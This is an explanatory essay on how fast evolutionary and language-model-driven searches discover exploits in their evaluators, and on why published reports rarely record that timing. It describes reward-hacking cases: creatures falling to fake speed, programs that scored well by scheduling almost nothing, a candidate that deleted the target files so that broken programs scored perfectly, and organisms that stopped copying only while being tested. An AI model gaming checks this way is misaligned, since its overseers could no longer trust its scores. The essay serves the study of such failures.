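# How quickly blind search finds exploits in its evaluator, and what affects the speed

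## What are blind search and evaluator exploits, and how is speed of discovery counted?

An evolutionary algorithm finds designs by trial and selection. It produces a batch of candidates, scores each one automatically, keeps the better ones, and alters and recombines them to make the next batch. Researchers have used the method to design lenses, robot gaits and patches for faulty software. The person running the search supplies the scoring program, called the evaluator or fitness function, and the search is then guided only by the score. This works well as long as high scores go to good designs. If bad designs can also score highly, the search often ends with candidates that score very well but are useless, which are called evaluator exploits. It is hard to say how long a search takes to produce one, partly because people count the time in units that don't convert easily.

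In a famous early case from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated physical world. He wanted them to move across land, so he scored each one on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), they evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over. Falling converted a tall body's potential energy into speed, which was all the evaluator measured. Some creatures somersaulted, which kept them moving a bit longer. Sims prevented this exploit by running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until each creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, so that it had already collapsed when scoring began.

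### The loop, and the sense in which it is blind

Sims's runs illustrate the whole procedure. They used an encoding, which is a format for writing candidates down. Each creature was described by a graph whose nodes represented body parts and their joints, and whose connections represented how the parts attach. Smaller graphs inside the nodes represented the neurons driving them. The program filled a population, typically of 300, with random graphs. It then built each creature from its graph, ran it in the simulated world for about ten seconds, and gave it a single score for how well it did. The top fifth survived, and their offspring filled the other 240 places, with higher scorers producing more offspring. About 40% of the offspring came from one parent and the rest combined two. The program also made random changes to many of them, such as slightly resizing a part, adding a new part, or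 rewiring a neuron. It then scored the new population and repeated the process for 50 to 100 rounds.

"Blind" describes the changes, not the selection. When the program lengthens a limb, it has no information about whether a longer limb will score better, and it makes harmful changes as readily as useful ones. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution lacks "the foresight and intentionality of human creativity". Selection does use information, but only the score. An evaluator that measures only speed gives a fall and a walk at the same speed the same score, so Sims's program could favor falling without anything in it looking for a loophole. Presumably some random change made a body taller, the taller body picked up a little more speed as it toppled, and selection kept it because its score was higher.

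When a language model writes the changes, the search can be more or less blind. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes the usual version of that loop, in which the system picks a parent program by score, puts its source code and the problem description into a prompt, gets back an edit, scores the result and stores it. The changes no longer come from a random number generator, but the score still determines which programs survive.

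### Omissions and bugs

Sims's falling creatures exploited an omission. The simulator handled gravity and measured speed correctly, but Sims wanted locomotion and had specified only speed.

Other exploits rely on a bug in the simulator or the test code, and Sims ran into those as well. When he scored creatures on swimming, some reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly. The simulator approximated motion in small steps, and fast movement caused errors that added up to free energy. When he scored them on jumping, some knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, his web page about the project, points to a video of such bloopers. Sims could have fixed the physics and kept his swimming score, whereas an exploit that relies on an omission in the score calls for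 a different score.

The same split appears when the candidates are programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed 600 logged runs in which a language model edited programs, and re-ran leading programs to check whether they did the work. One task was to schedule 300 transactions for high throughput. The best program scored about five times the baseline by placing only 3 of them, which an omission in the scorer allowed. Another task was to plan cheap data broadcasts over a network. The flaw there was closer to a bug. The simulator took its prices from network data that the candidate itself submitted, so a plan could be scored at a fraction of its true cost.

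Papers on this newer kind of search usually call evaluator exploits "reward hacking" or "evaluation hacking". *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs, describes them as a frequent failure pattern.

A surprising result is an exploit only if it fails the intended task, and somebody usually has to examine the candidate to establish that. Lehman and colleagues report that Babak Hodjat evolved a signal-routing solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected a fault in the scoring, but the solution passed when they tested it on every possible case.

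### Generations, evaluations, tokens and hours

Suppose somebody reports that an exploit turned up after 20 generations. A generation is one round of variation and selection over the whole population, so the amount of searching behind the "20" depends on how many candidates each round scores:

evaluations = generations × candidates scored per generation

An evaluation is one scoring of one candidate. Over 20 generations, a population of 20 requires 400 evaluations, Sims's population of 300 requires 6,000, and a population of 10,000 requires 200,000. Some algorithms breed only one candidate per generation. *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (2014) notes that for these algorithms, the number of generations equals the number of evaluations, apart from those for the starting population. Twenty generations could therefore mean barely more than 20 evaluations.

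Comparisons between algorithms can be unfair when they count generations instead of evaluations. Ravber, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum number of generations as a stopping criterion considered harmful*, found a case in which one algorithm used 50 times more evaluations in a single generation, which gave it a considerable advantage in any comparison that stopped all algorithms at the same generation. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking in Optimization*, advise anyone who reports generations to report evaluations too.

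The benchmarking platform described in *COCO* (2016) measures runtime in evaluations because the count doesn't depend on the machine, the programming language or the programmer's skill. But counting evaluations hides differences in the resources used. When a language model writes the candidates, much of that use is in tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads and produces. Oved and colleagues measured an average of about 23,000 tokens per candidate with the search method OpenEvolve and 34,000 with another method, AdaEvolve. On one task, one method used 1.9 times as many tokens as another for the same number of candidates. Later candidates also use more tokens than earlier ones, because the prompt includes the current program and part of the archive, and both grow during a run. Ishibashi and colleagues stopped their runs at 40 million tokens instead of at a fixed number of candidates.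 At the averages that Oved and colleagues measured, that limit would allow about 1,700 candidates from OpenEvolve or 1,200 from AdaEvolve.

Wall time, meaning hours on the clock, is the hardest measure to convert into the others. A Sims run of 100 generations, or 30,000 evaluations, took around three hours on a 32-processor computer from the early 1990s. A run in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took about three and a half hours on a modern graphics processor for 25 iterations of one new candidate each. An exploit that appeared "within three hours" might therefore have taken tens of thousands of attempts or about twenty.

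Evaluations are the natural unit for measuring how quickly blind search finds an exploit, because each one is a new chance to find one. The time to first exploit is the number of evaluations before the search finds its first exploit. Some runs end without finding one. These censored runs give only a lower bound, and leaving them out makes exploits look quicker to find than they are. Suppose ten runs have a limit of 5,000 evaluations each, and three find an exploit, after 800, 2,000 and 3,200 evaluations. The average over those three is 2,000. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues describe a standard measure, the expected running time, which divides the total evaluations in all the runs by the number of successes. Here that gives (6,000 + 35,000) / 3, or about 13,700.

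### Generated, spread, noticed

Even with a good unit, "the search found an exploit" can refer to the moment when the search generates and scores the exploit, when the exploit's copies and descendants fill the population, or when a person notices it, possibly much later.

Goldberg and Deb (1991), in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, worked out how long the spreading takes under selection alone, with no new variation. They start with a single copy of the best candidate in a population of *n*, and define the takeover time as the number of generations until *n* − 1 members are copies of it. Under a strong form of ranking selection, in which the top candidate gets two offspring on average, the middle one gets one and the bottom one gets none, the takeover time is roughly

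log₂ *n* + log₂(ln *n*)

For a population of 256 that is 8 + 2.5, so ten or eleven generations, or about 2,700 evaluations.

The selection rule matters enormously here. If the program hands out offspring in proportion to score, and the scores start out evenly spread between zero and the best, the approximation becomes *n* ln *n* − 1, which is about 1,400 generations for the same 256 candidates. The spread is slow because the best candidate barely outscores its closest rivals. An exploit is often in a much stronger position. Put one that scores five times as much as everything else into the same equations and it takes over in about seven generations. (These are idealised figures. They track the expected number of copies and ignore the chance that a lone exploit leaves no offspring at all.)

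Logged runs show the same tendency, though less clearly. In the transaction-scheduling task, Oved and colleagues say the search found the exploit early and with little effort. In the worst-affected run, the top 69 distinct programs all used it, and over a third of all candidates scored at the exploit's level. Ishibashi and colleagues warn of the same mechanism, in which a candidate with an inflated score dominates the choice of parents and all later candidates descend from it.

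An exploit's effect can spread to candidates that didn't inherit it. Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair experiment that scored candidates by comparing their output with target files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, and without those files, both it and the other candidates, which were still broken, received perfect scores.

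In that case the experimenters learned what had happened only by inspecting the programs by hand. Oved and colleagues caught the scheduling exploit by re-running programs after the search ended. Poudel and colleagues became suspicious because a program that was supposed to discard most of a language model's working memory scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 when nothing was discarded. The time at which people noticed an exploit is only an upper limit on when the search first found it, which could have been thousands of evaluations earlier.

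### What might change the pace

Four features of a search could plausibly make the first exploit appear sooner or later. Evaluator coverage is the share of the intended requirements, and of the situations that matter, that the evaluator checks. Sims's land evaluator checked speed but not how the creature achieved it. Search-space expressiveness is the range of candidates that the encoding and the permitted edits can produce. A version of Sims's system with fixed, squat bodies could never have produced a tall creature. Population variety is how much the candidates differ from one another at a given time. In Sims's case it often shrank as a run went on, though separate runs arrived at completely different ways of moving. Reward for difference is the extent to which selection favours unusual behaviour for its own sake, as it does in novelty search, which ignores the objective, and in MAP-Elites,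 which keeps the best scorer in each of many categories of behaviour.

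## What sets the waiting time in principle?

Start with a search that has no selection at all and just scores one random candidate after another. Every evaluation has the same probability *p* of hitting an exploit, regardless of what came before. The chance of finding at least one exploit in *N* evaluations is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

and the average wait for the first one is 1/*p* evaluations.

Suppose *p* is 1/2,000 and the search scores 100 candidates per generation. The average wait is 2,000 evaluations, or 20 generations. The median is shorter, at about 14 generations, because a few very long waits raise the average. About one run in twenty finds an exploit in its first generation, and about one in twenty takes more than 60 generations. Two runs of the same search on the same task can therefore differ this much by chance alone.

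In this kind of waiting, the expected time remaining doesn't depend on how long the search has already run. If the average wait is 2,000 evaluations, a run that has gone 2,000 without an exploit still has another 2,000 to go on average. About 37% of runs get that far without finding one, so a search stopped at that point is only weak evidence that there was no exploit to find.

### The race with the intended solution

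Usually the search could also find what the experimenter actually wanted. Say each evaluation hits the exploit with probability *a* and the intended solution with probability *b*. The exploit comes first with probability

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If the search finds exploits at a rate of 1/2,000 and genuine solutions at a rate of 1/50,000, an exploit comes first about 96% of the time. This probability depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If both become ten times rarer, the expected waiting times are ten times longer, but the probability is still 96%. If the experimenter makes only the exploit ten times rarer, it still comes first 71% of the time.

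An exploit may have the higher rate partly because it is simpler. Lehman and colleagues remark that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than achieving the desired outcome. A simple behaviour can often be encoded in many ways, and random edits are more likely to produce a behaviour that has many encodings.

*Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) describes eight small two-wheeled robots that evolved to drive towards a lamp in the middle of their pen. Four numbers controlled each robot, and each number could take 16 values, which makes 65,536 possible controllers. The textbook controller, from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, swings the robot slightly left and right as the light shifts from one side to the other. Many runs instead settled on a robot that turned constantly in one direction and looped its way to the lamp by tightening or loosening the curve.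 According to Lehman and colleagues, later analysis showed that spinning took up an "extremely large" part of the space of controllers. The textbook solution needs a delicate balance and takes up a tiny part.

Spinning was a valid solution, since the robots did reach the lamp, so the case doesn't involve a gap in the evaluator. It illustrates only the effect of volume, and it isn't a clean test of that. Watson and colleagues offered spinning's larger share of the search space as one hypothesis among several. The looping robots also appeared to perform better than the hand-designed ones, perhaps because they could drive faster without overshooting, and selection would have favoured them for their performance alone.

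Evolutionary biologists have isolated the effect of volume more carefully. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, simulated populations in which many genotypes (encodings) produce the same phenotype (outcome), as many RNA sequences fold into the same shape. The time to discover a phenotype was roughly inversely proportional to the share of genotypes that produce it. Since a few phenotypes account for most genotypes, some outcomes turn up far sooner than others. The same effect may shape RNA in nature. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* describes work by Dingle and colleagues, who picked RNA sequences uniformly at random. Even without selection, their shapes closely matched those of natural RNA in properties such as the number of stems.

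The formula for the race also understates the advantage of appearing first. If an exploit's descendants fill the population in ten generations of 100 candidates, the intended solution, at a rate of 1/50,000, has a 2% chance of appearing in those 1,000 evaluations. After that, a random edit has to turn an exploit into the intended solution, which could be much harder than reaching it from the original population. Even if the intended solution appears, it survives only if it scores about as well as the exploit.

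*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* tested this kind of race in simulation, using Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, stick figures that a program grows from a short list of numbers. A population of 500 could move to a common figure that was somewhat fitter than the starting one, or to a rare figure that was fitter still. When the common figure's advantage over the starting one was large enough, it usually took over before the rare figure had appeared. An exploit that is both easier to reach and higher-scoring than the intended solution would have a greater advantage than the common figure, which was easier to reach but less fit than the rare one.

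### Rewarded and unrewarded steps

Many exploits probably need several changes, not the single lucky hit assumed so far. The wait for these depends mostly on whether the evaluator rewards versions with only some of the changes.

Suppose an exploit takes three changes, each with a probability of 1/1,000 per evaluation. If each change raises the score, selection keeps the first while the search waits for the second, and keeps both while it waits for the third. The total is about 3,000 evaluations. If the first two changes are worthless on their own and selection discards them, all three have to happen in the same candidate:

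1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000,000

So the same exploit takes three thousand evaluations or a billion. Changes that neither help nor hurt fall somewhere in between, because a half-finished candidate can survive by luck. (The figure of 3,000 is also slightly optimistic for a population. It treats every improved candidate as the parent of everything that follows, when in practice its descendants need a few generations to spread.)

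Sims's falling creatures look like an exploit that search finds quickly, since each bit of extra height presumably raised the score. The path to his jumping exploit may have been less gradual, because the collision fault needed a particular kind of contact.

If the changes can come in any order, the wait is shorter still. At the start, any of the three will do, so the first takes about 333 evaluations, the second 500 and the last 1,000, or roughly 1,830 in total. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) derives the general result for *L* steps that each have probability *p* per generation. In a fixed order the wait grows in proportion to *L*. In any order it is approximately

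(ln *L* + 0.58) / *p*

so that even a billion steps take only about 21 times as long as one. *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010) makes the same point with a word-guessing game. The word has 20,000 letters from an alphabet of 40, and the player guesses all of them in every round. A player who keeps the correct letters needs about 390 rounds on average. One who has to get every letter right at once needs 40²⁰’⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 32,000 digits.

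Rewarded steps also make very early discoveries rarer. An exploit that needs one change of probability 1/3,000 and an exploit that needs three rewarded changes in a fixed order, each of probability 1/1,000, both take 3,000 evaluations on average. But the chance of finding the exploit within 100 evaluations is about 1 in 30 for the first and about 1 in 6,500 for the second. If an exploit turns up in the first generation or two, it was probably a single edit away or already present in the starting population.

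### Exact results for simple algorithms

Theorists have proved versions of these results for real but very simple evolutionary algorithms. They most often study the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which keeps one string of *n* bits. In each step it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/*n*, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original. They analyse the first hitting time, which is the number of evaluations before the algorithm first produces the best-scoring string. If that string is an exploit, the first hitting time is an upper limit on the time to first exploit, and the two are equal when there is no other exploit.

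On the easiest standard problem, OneMax, the score is the number of ones in the string, so every correct bit earns a reward. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, worked out the average time very precisely, and *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives it as

*e n* ln *n* − 1.8925 *n* + (*e*/2) ln *n* + 0.5978…

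where *e* is about 2.718. The method is the same as in the three-step example, adding up the waiting times for successive improvements. When only a few bits are wrong, say *m* of them, the chance that a step improves the score is about *m*/(*en*). Progress therefore slows as the string gets better. For 100 bits, the last correction alone takes about 270 evaluations, a quarter of the whole run, and that final wait follows the no-memory pattern described at the start.

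The needle-in-a-haystack problem is the other extreme, in which one string scores 1 and all the others score 0. Doerr (2020), in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, cites a result by Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer that the algorithm needs about 1.58 × 2ⁿ evaluations. That is more than the 2ⁿ needed by random guessing, probably because the algorithm flips no bits in about 37% of its steps and re-evaluates the string it has just scored.

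Jump functions lie in between. They reward each correct bit until the string is *m* bits from perfect, and then the score collapses until all *m* are right. The search climbs easily to the edge of the gap and has to cross it in one step. Doerr, Le and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Genetic Algorithms*, put the average time at about *e* × *n*ᵐ. For a string of 100 bits, the formulas give:

| What the evaluator rewards | Average evaluations |
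| --- | --- |
| Every correct bit (OneMax) | 1,070 |
| Every correct bit, but the last two must come together | 27,000 |
| Every correct bit, but the last three must come together | 2.7 million |
| Only the complete string (needle) | 2 × 10³⁰ |

The size of the edits changes these numbers a lot. If the algorithm flips three bits on average instead of one, the three-bit gap takes about 740,000 evaluations instead of 2.7 million. For an eight-bit gap, Doerr and colleagues drew the flip rate at random, with occasional large values, and the search was at least 2,000 times faster than with the usual setting. So a search that sometimes makes big edits may quickly find an exploit that would take a long time to reach with small ones.

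A wider target also helps. *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (2024) analyses an algorithm that flips exactly one bit per step and succeeds when it gets within *k* bits of the needle. For small *k*, the average time on *n*-bit strings is roughly 2ⁿ divided by the number of strings exactly *k* bits from the needle. With 100 bits, tolerating one wrong bit cuts the wait about a hundredfold, and tolerating two cuts it nearly 5,000-fold. But dividing 2 × 10³⁰ steps by 5,000 still leaves about 4 × 10²⁶, far too many to run, so this tolerance makes a search practical only if the target is already fairly large or the score gives some guidance.

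Guidance from the score can also slow the search. Doerr describes a "trap" function on which the (1+1) algorithm can take on the order of *n*ⁿ evaluations, because the score leads it away from the best string. Checking every string would take only 2ⁿ. The search can be slow even when the score leads to the best string. *On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm* proves that the algorithm needs exponential time on a certain function with a single peak. The usual way to build such a function is to make the uphill path exponentially long.

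These theorems are about simple functions on bit strings, and nobody knows which of those functions a particular simulator or test suite resembles. I trust the theorems much more for their ordering of cases than for any number. In that ordering, search is fast when each step is rewarded, slower when it has to cross a short gap without reward, and hopeless when only the target itself is rewarded.

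### Where the four features enter

With selection in play, the discovery rate at any moment depends on which candidates are in the population. For a search that makes each new candidate from one parent, it is a sum over the possible parents:

*p* = sum of (chance of picking the parent) × (chance that an edit turns that parent into an exploit)

Evaluator coverage determines which candidates count as exploits. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) cites a result by Igel and Toussaint for a search that gets no guidance from the scores and never scores the same candidate twice. If *m* of the *X* candidates are exploits, the search takes (*X* + 1)/(*m* + 1) evaluations on average to find the first one. With a million candidates and 499 exploits, the average is 2,000 evaluations. If an extra check catches 400 of those exploits, the average rises to 10,000.

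Coverage also affects which steps toward an exploit are rewarded. Suppose a new check removes the reward for the second step of the earlier three-step exploit, so that selection discards it. The second and third changes then have to happen together, which raises the wait from 3,000 evaluations to about a million, even though the finished exploit's score is unchanged. More detailed scoring could shorten the wait by giving partial credit to a half-built exploit.

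How much the search space can express affects both which exploits exist and the chance of reaching them. A richer encoding can make exploits slower or quicker to find. If it doubles the million candidates to two million and adds no exploits, the wait doubles from 2,000 to 4,000 evaluations. If the new candidates contain exploits at the same density as the old ones, the wait hardly changes, and it falls only if the density is higher. The permitted edits have a more predictable effect, since an edit that makes three changes at once can cross a gap that would stop a search that makes one change at a time.

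Population variety determines how many different parents the sum covers. Suppose one kind of parent in a hundred is close to an exploit, and an edit to such a parent produces the exploit one time in twenty. In a well-mixed population, the discovery rate is 1/2,000 per edit. If the population has converged on a single kind, the rate is either 1/20 or zero. The average rate over many runs is the same, but a few runs find the exploit almost at once and the rest don't find it until the population shifts to a kind that is close to it.

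Variety can do more when the algorithm combines parents. Doerr, Echarghaoui and colleagues (2023), in *Lasting Diversity and Superior Runtime Guarantees for the (μ+1) Genetic Algorithm*, proved that on jump functions with a gap of at least three bits, recombination in a suitably sized population speeds up the search by a factor of at least about *n* compared with many algorithms that only mutate. They also note that theorists have proved such advantages for only a few, mostly artificial problems. A bigger population can also slow the search. *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms on Fitness Function with Time-linkage Property* (2020) cites Witt's upper bound on the running time for OneMax, which increases with population size, as one would expect on a problem with a clear slope, where a single parent is enough.

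Rewarding difference changes how likely the search is to pick each parent. If a MAP-Elites archive has 1,000 filled cells and each half-finished version of the three-step exploit has its own cell, the search picks any given cell once in 1,000 evaluations on average. The chance of then making the right edit is also 1/1,000, so each of the last two steps takes about a million evaluations. The total is roughly two million, compared with 3,000 for a search that follows rewarded steps and a billion for one that throws the half-finished versions away.

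### Assumptions that fail in real runs

The formulas for independent trials assume a constant *p*, but selection changes *p* during a run. In OneMax with 100 bits, the chance that the next evaluation produces the complete string is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ when ten bits are wrong and 1/270 when one is. The chance of success can therefore stay negligible for most of a run and rise only near the end, so a low discovery rate measured early on is a poor guide to the later rate. The rate can also fall, for instance when the population converges on a design from which no single edit leads to an exploit.

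Schaper and Louis stress that populations drift among genotypes with the same phenotype, and that this drift changes which new phenotypes are one mutation away. A search can therefore get closer to an exploit even while its best score stays flat.

The discovery rate *p* also differs between tasks, so averaging it over tasks can mislead. Suppose half the tasks have a rate of 1/200 and half have 1/200,000. The average rate is about 1/400, which suggests a wait of 400 evaluations, but the true average wait is about 100,000 and the median is about 1,000. After 2,000 evaluations, nearly all the runs on the easy tasks have found their exploit, and the rate among the remaining runs is about 1/190,000. Somebody who pooled the runs would see the discovery rate fall as the search went on, even though it stayed constant in every run.

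## How often do reports say when an exploit was found?

To estimate a discovery rate, we need to know how many exploits a search found and how many evaluations it ran. Published accounts of exploits almost never include the number of evaluations. The best-known collection has eleven items about badly specified scores and software bugs, and none gives the number of generations or evaluations before the exploit appeared.

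### Eleven items without a count

Lehman and colleagues gathered that collection by sending a call for anecdotes to digital evolution researchers' mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nearly all the evaluator exploits fall into two of its four categories. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers scores that left something out, and "unintended debugging" covers bugs in simulators and other software. The first has five titled items and the second has six. Several items contain more than one story, so the eleven describe about two dozen incidents.

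| What the item says about time | Items | Subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A count of generations or evaluations before the exploit | 0 | |
| A vague phrase about when the exploit appeared | 3 | Program repair; organisms that played dead; aircraft brakes |
| A relative duration, but not for an exploit | 1 | Robot arms with disabled parts |
| Nothing | 7 | Falling and pole-vaulting creatures; networks that ignored their inputs; lenses, carbon and rock layers; faulty simulated physics; tic-tac-toe; robots that climbed walls; the video game Q*bert |

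For the program repair run in which one candidate deleted its target files, the item gives the timing only as "after several generations". "Several" might mean three or fifteen, and the item doesn't give the population size, so readers can't convert the phrase into a number of evaluations.

The organisms that played dead were self-copying programs. To study how they cope with high mutation rates, Charles Ofria needed to stop them from getting faster at copying themselves. His system paused at every mutation, timed the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant at first and "later" began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that did the speed-boosting tasks only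 some of the time, so some passed the test by luck. The item gives the order of events but no dates, and even a date for the rise in copying rates would be only an upper limit on when the first organism that stopped copying in the test appeared.

The relative duration comes from David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen, who were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. A bug had disabled the arm's main motor, and the evolved networks compensated by whipping the elbow back and forth until the whole robot turned. The arm did reach the target, so this was a valid solution to a harder problem. The original duration isn't given, so we can't calculate how long evolution took after the change.

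A few other phrases mention time or length but don't give the time it took to find an exploit. The tic-tac-toe program won by making an absurdly distant move "right away", which crashed its opponents when they ran out of memory, but "right away" refers to the point in the game. The 100,000 frames in the Q*bert item are the limit on one game. In the item about the video game NERO, robots "consistently" evolved a wiggle that let them walk up walls. "Consistently" describes how often the exploit appeared, which suggests that it was easy to find, but not how long it took. The closest thing to a count is 5,000 generations, in another part of the collection, but that is for a circuit evolved by Adrian Thompson that did what he wanted.

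### The aircraft brakes

"Almost immediately" is the only one of the three vague phrases that suggests a speed. It comes from a 1997 experiment in which Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable that unwinds from two drums, and the software decides how hard to brake the drums. Feldt thought the problem was difficult and expected to wait many generations, but the search almost immediately produced nearly perfect programs, which seemed to stop even heavy bombers smoothly.

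Feldt was suspicious and looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, but there wasn't one. The fault was in how the simulator calculated the force when the hook catches the cable. Numbers too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero, so the simulator could record a force of zero when a program braked with enormous force. The evaluator then treated the landing as having put no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

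Lehman and colleagues cite a journal article, *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), as the source for the experiment. The article describes the brake problem in detail and gives the size of the search behind "almost immediately". A program had to stop the aircraft within 335 metres without exceeding limits on the force in the cable, the force on the hook and the deceleration of the pilot. Three of the four requirements are upper limits that a force of zero would satisfy. Feldt ran the search 80 times, with 1,000 programs per generation for 200 generations, and scored each program on 25 simulated landings. That makes about 200,000 evaluations per run and 16 million in all, which took five days.

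The article never mentions the overflow. Its results can't be the ones in the anecdote, because the programs were far from perfect. Feldt tested the best program from each of the 80 runs on 10,000 landings. The most successful failed 392 of them, and the least successful failed 3,609. Presumably he had fixed the simulator by then. He refers to "initial experiments", but only to explain why he tried a high mutation rate. He also calls it "crucial" that the evaluation environment contain no errors, since every program depends on it. He may have learned this from the exploit, but he could also have meant it as a general precaution.

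Feldt's later work on the same problem doesn't report when the exploit was found either. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999), he describes 400 runs, again with 1,000 programs and 200 generations, but his account of the experiment doesn't mention the exploit. In his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), he concludes that the task was too hard for the algorithm.

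The early runs produced an exploit "almost immediately", while 16 million evaluations failed to produce a program that met the requirements in every test. If the settings were similar, the exploit's discovery rate must have been far higher than the intended solution's, but these publications don't give enough information to calculate it. With 1,000 programs per generation, an exploit in the random starting population would have taken at most 1,000 evaluations, and one in the tenth generation up to 10,000. Someone who expected to wait a hundred generations could describe either as "almost immediately", and the early runs might have used a different population size.

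### A public list with no column for time

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, maintains another well-known record, a spreadsheet of "specification gaming" examples. It covers a wider range of systems, including many that use reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

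A copy of the spreadsheet, published as *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries and eight columns. No column records time to discovery, and none of the 62 descriptions gives the number of generations, evaluations or training steps before the behaviour appeared.

Fourteen of the list's entries cite the Lehman collection as a source, so the two records don't provide independent evidence about those cases. One of the fourteen is the aircraft exploit, for which the list gives Feldt's 1998 article as the original source. That article doesn't say the exploit happened, so it can't show when the exploit appeared.

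Without a column for counts, anyone who wants timings has to go through the original papers one at a time. Those papers may still contain counts, since most descriptions are a sentence or two long and may leave out a learning curve or a log.

### Why the counts are missing, and which way that tilts the record

Part of the explanation is that a researcher who notices an exploit ordinarily fixes the evaluator and starts again. The exploit got in the way of the research question, so the researcher isn't interested in when it was found. Lehman and colleagues add that many researchers consider surprise too subjective for a scientific paper, and that papers conventionally report the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones.

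This practice hides quick exploits in particular. If a search finds a loophole on the first afternoon, the experimenter probably closes it before the runs that will go into the paper, which can make the published results misleading. For example, an earlier version of Feldt's task produced an exploit almost immediately, but Feldt's article reports none in 80 runs totaling 16 million evaluations. As a rule of thumb, when a series of trials has no successes, the true rate is below about three divided by the number of trials, with 95% confidence. Judging by the 80 runs alone, a reader would conclude that an exploit takes more than five million evaluations on average.

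Fixing exploits also changes what later timings measure. Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, and first scored them on the greatest height reached by their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall, motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, and some creatures evolved into a long pole with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the energy model allowed. The physicists patched the model, the search broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. In cases like these, the search tends to find the easiest exploit first. Once that exploit is fixed, the time to find the second is measured on a stricter evaluator, and will usually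 be longer.

Noticing an exploit late also makes the search seem slower to find it than it was. Some exploits are never noticed, which makes exploits look rarer than they are. It's hard to say how their absence affects the average time, because they might be subtle exploits that take a long time to find or early ones that resemble ordinary good results.

Other gaps make exploits look faster than they are. Nobody submits an anecdote about a search that ran for a month and found no loophole, so the record leaves out runs that stopped before finding an exploit. A collection of surprises probably also favours quick exploits, since a difficult problem that appears to be solved in minutes makes a good story. Suppose 100 groups each run a search in which the average wait for an exploit is 1,000 iterations. By chance, about five will find one in the first 50. If only those five report it, the average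 reported wait will be about 25 iterations, 40 times shorter than the true average.

The preference for surprise can also favour slow exploits, if they are ingenious enough. Ofria's organisms are memorable for how they passed his test, however long the exploit took to appear. Exploits that the experimenter expected don't qualify. Memory may also have affected the reports. The accounts are first-hand, and Lehman and colleagues describe the collection as fact-checked, but Feldt's experiment was more than twenty years old when the article came out in 2020.

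These distortions work in opposite directions, and there is no data on how large any of them is, so nobody can correct the reported times by, say, doubling them. The figure of 32 anecdotes out of 90 doesn't help, because it measures the editors' selection. We would need to know how many searches the contributors and their colleagues had run, and nobody does. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers in the field about how often they experience surprise. That would help with estimating frequency, though people are unlikely to remember evaluation counts.

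The collection does show that exploits occur in many kinds of search and with many kinds of evaluator, and that at least one exploit came much sooner than an informed person expected.

### What an ordinary log would give

A usable estimate doesn't require a special experiment. For example, a project might do 40 runs of 200 iterations each, scoring one candidate per iteration. Ten runs find their first exploit after a combined 900 iterations, and the other 30 find none.

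The ten successful runs took an average of 90 iterations to find an exploit. People retelling the result would probably quote this figure, but it is too low to be the average wait. If the wait averaged 90 iterations and the rate were constant, about 36 of the 40 runs would have found an exploit within 200 iterations, and only ten did.

The expected running time counts the 6,000 iterations in the 30 clean runs as well, which puts the discovery rate at

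10 / (900 + 6,000) = 10 / 6,900

or one exploit per 690 iterations. At that rate, about ten runs in 40 should find an exploit within 200 iterations, which matches the log.

The naive average mostly reflects when the experimenter stopped. If each iteration has a 1/690 chance of success, the runs that succeed within 200 iterations will take about 95 on average, because later successes aren't counted. If the runs are twice as long, about 18 of the 40 will succeed, after an average of roughly 180 iterations. So two laboratories could run the same search on the same task and report averages that differ by about a factor of two, only because one had a larger computing budget.

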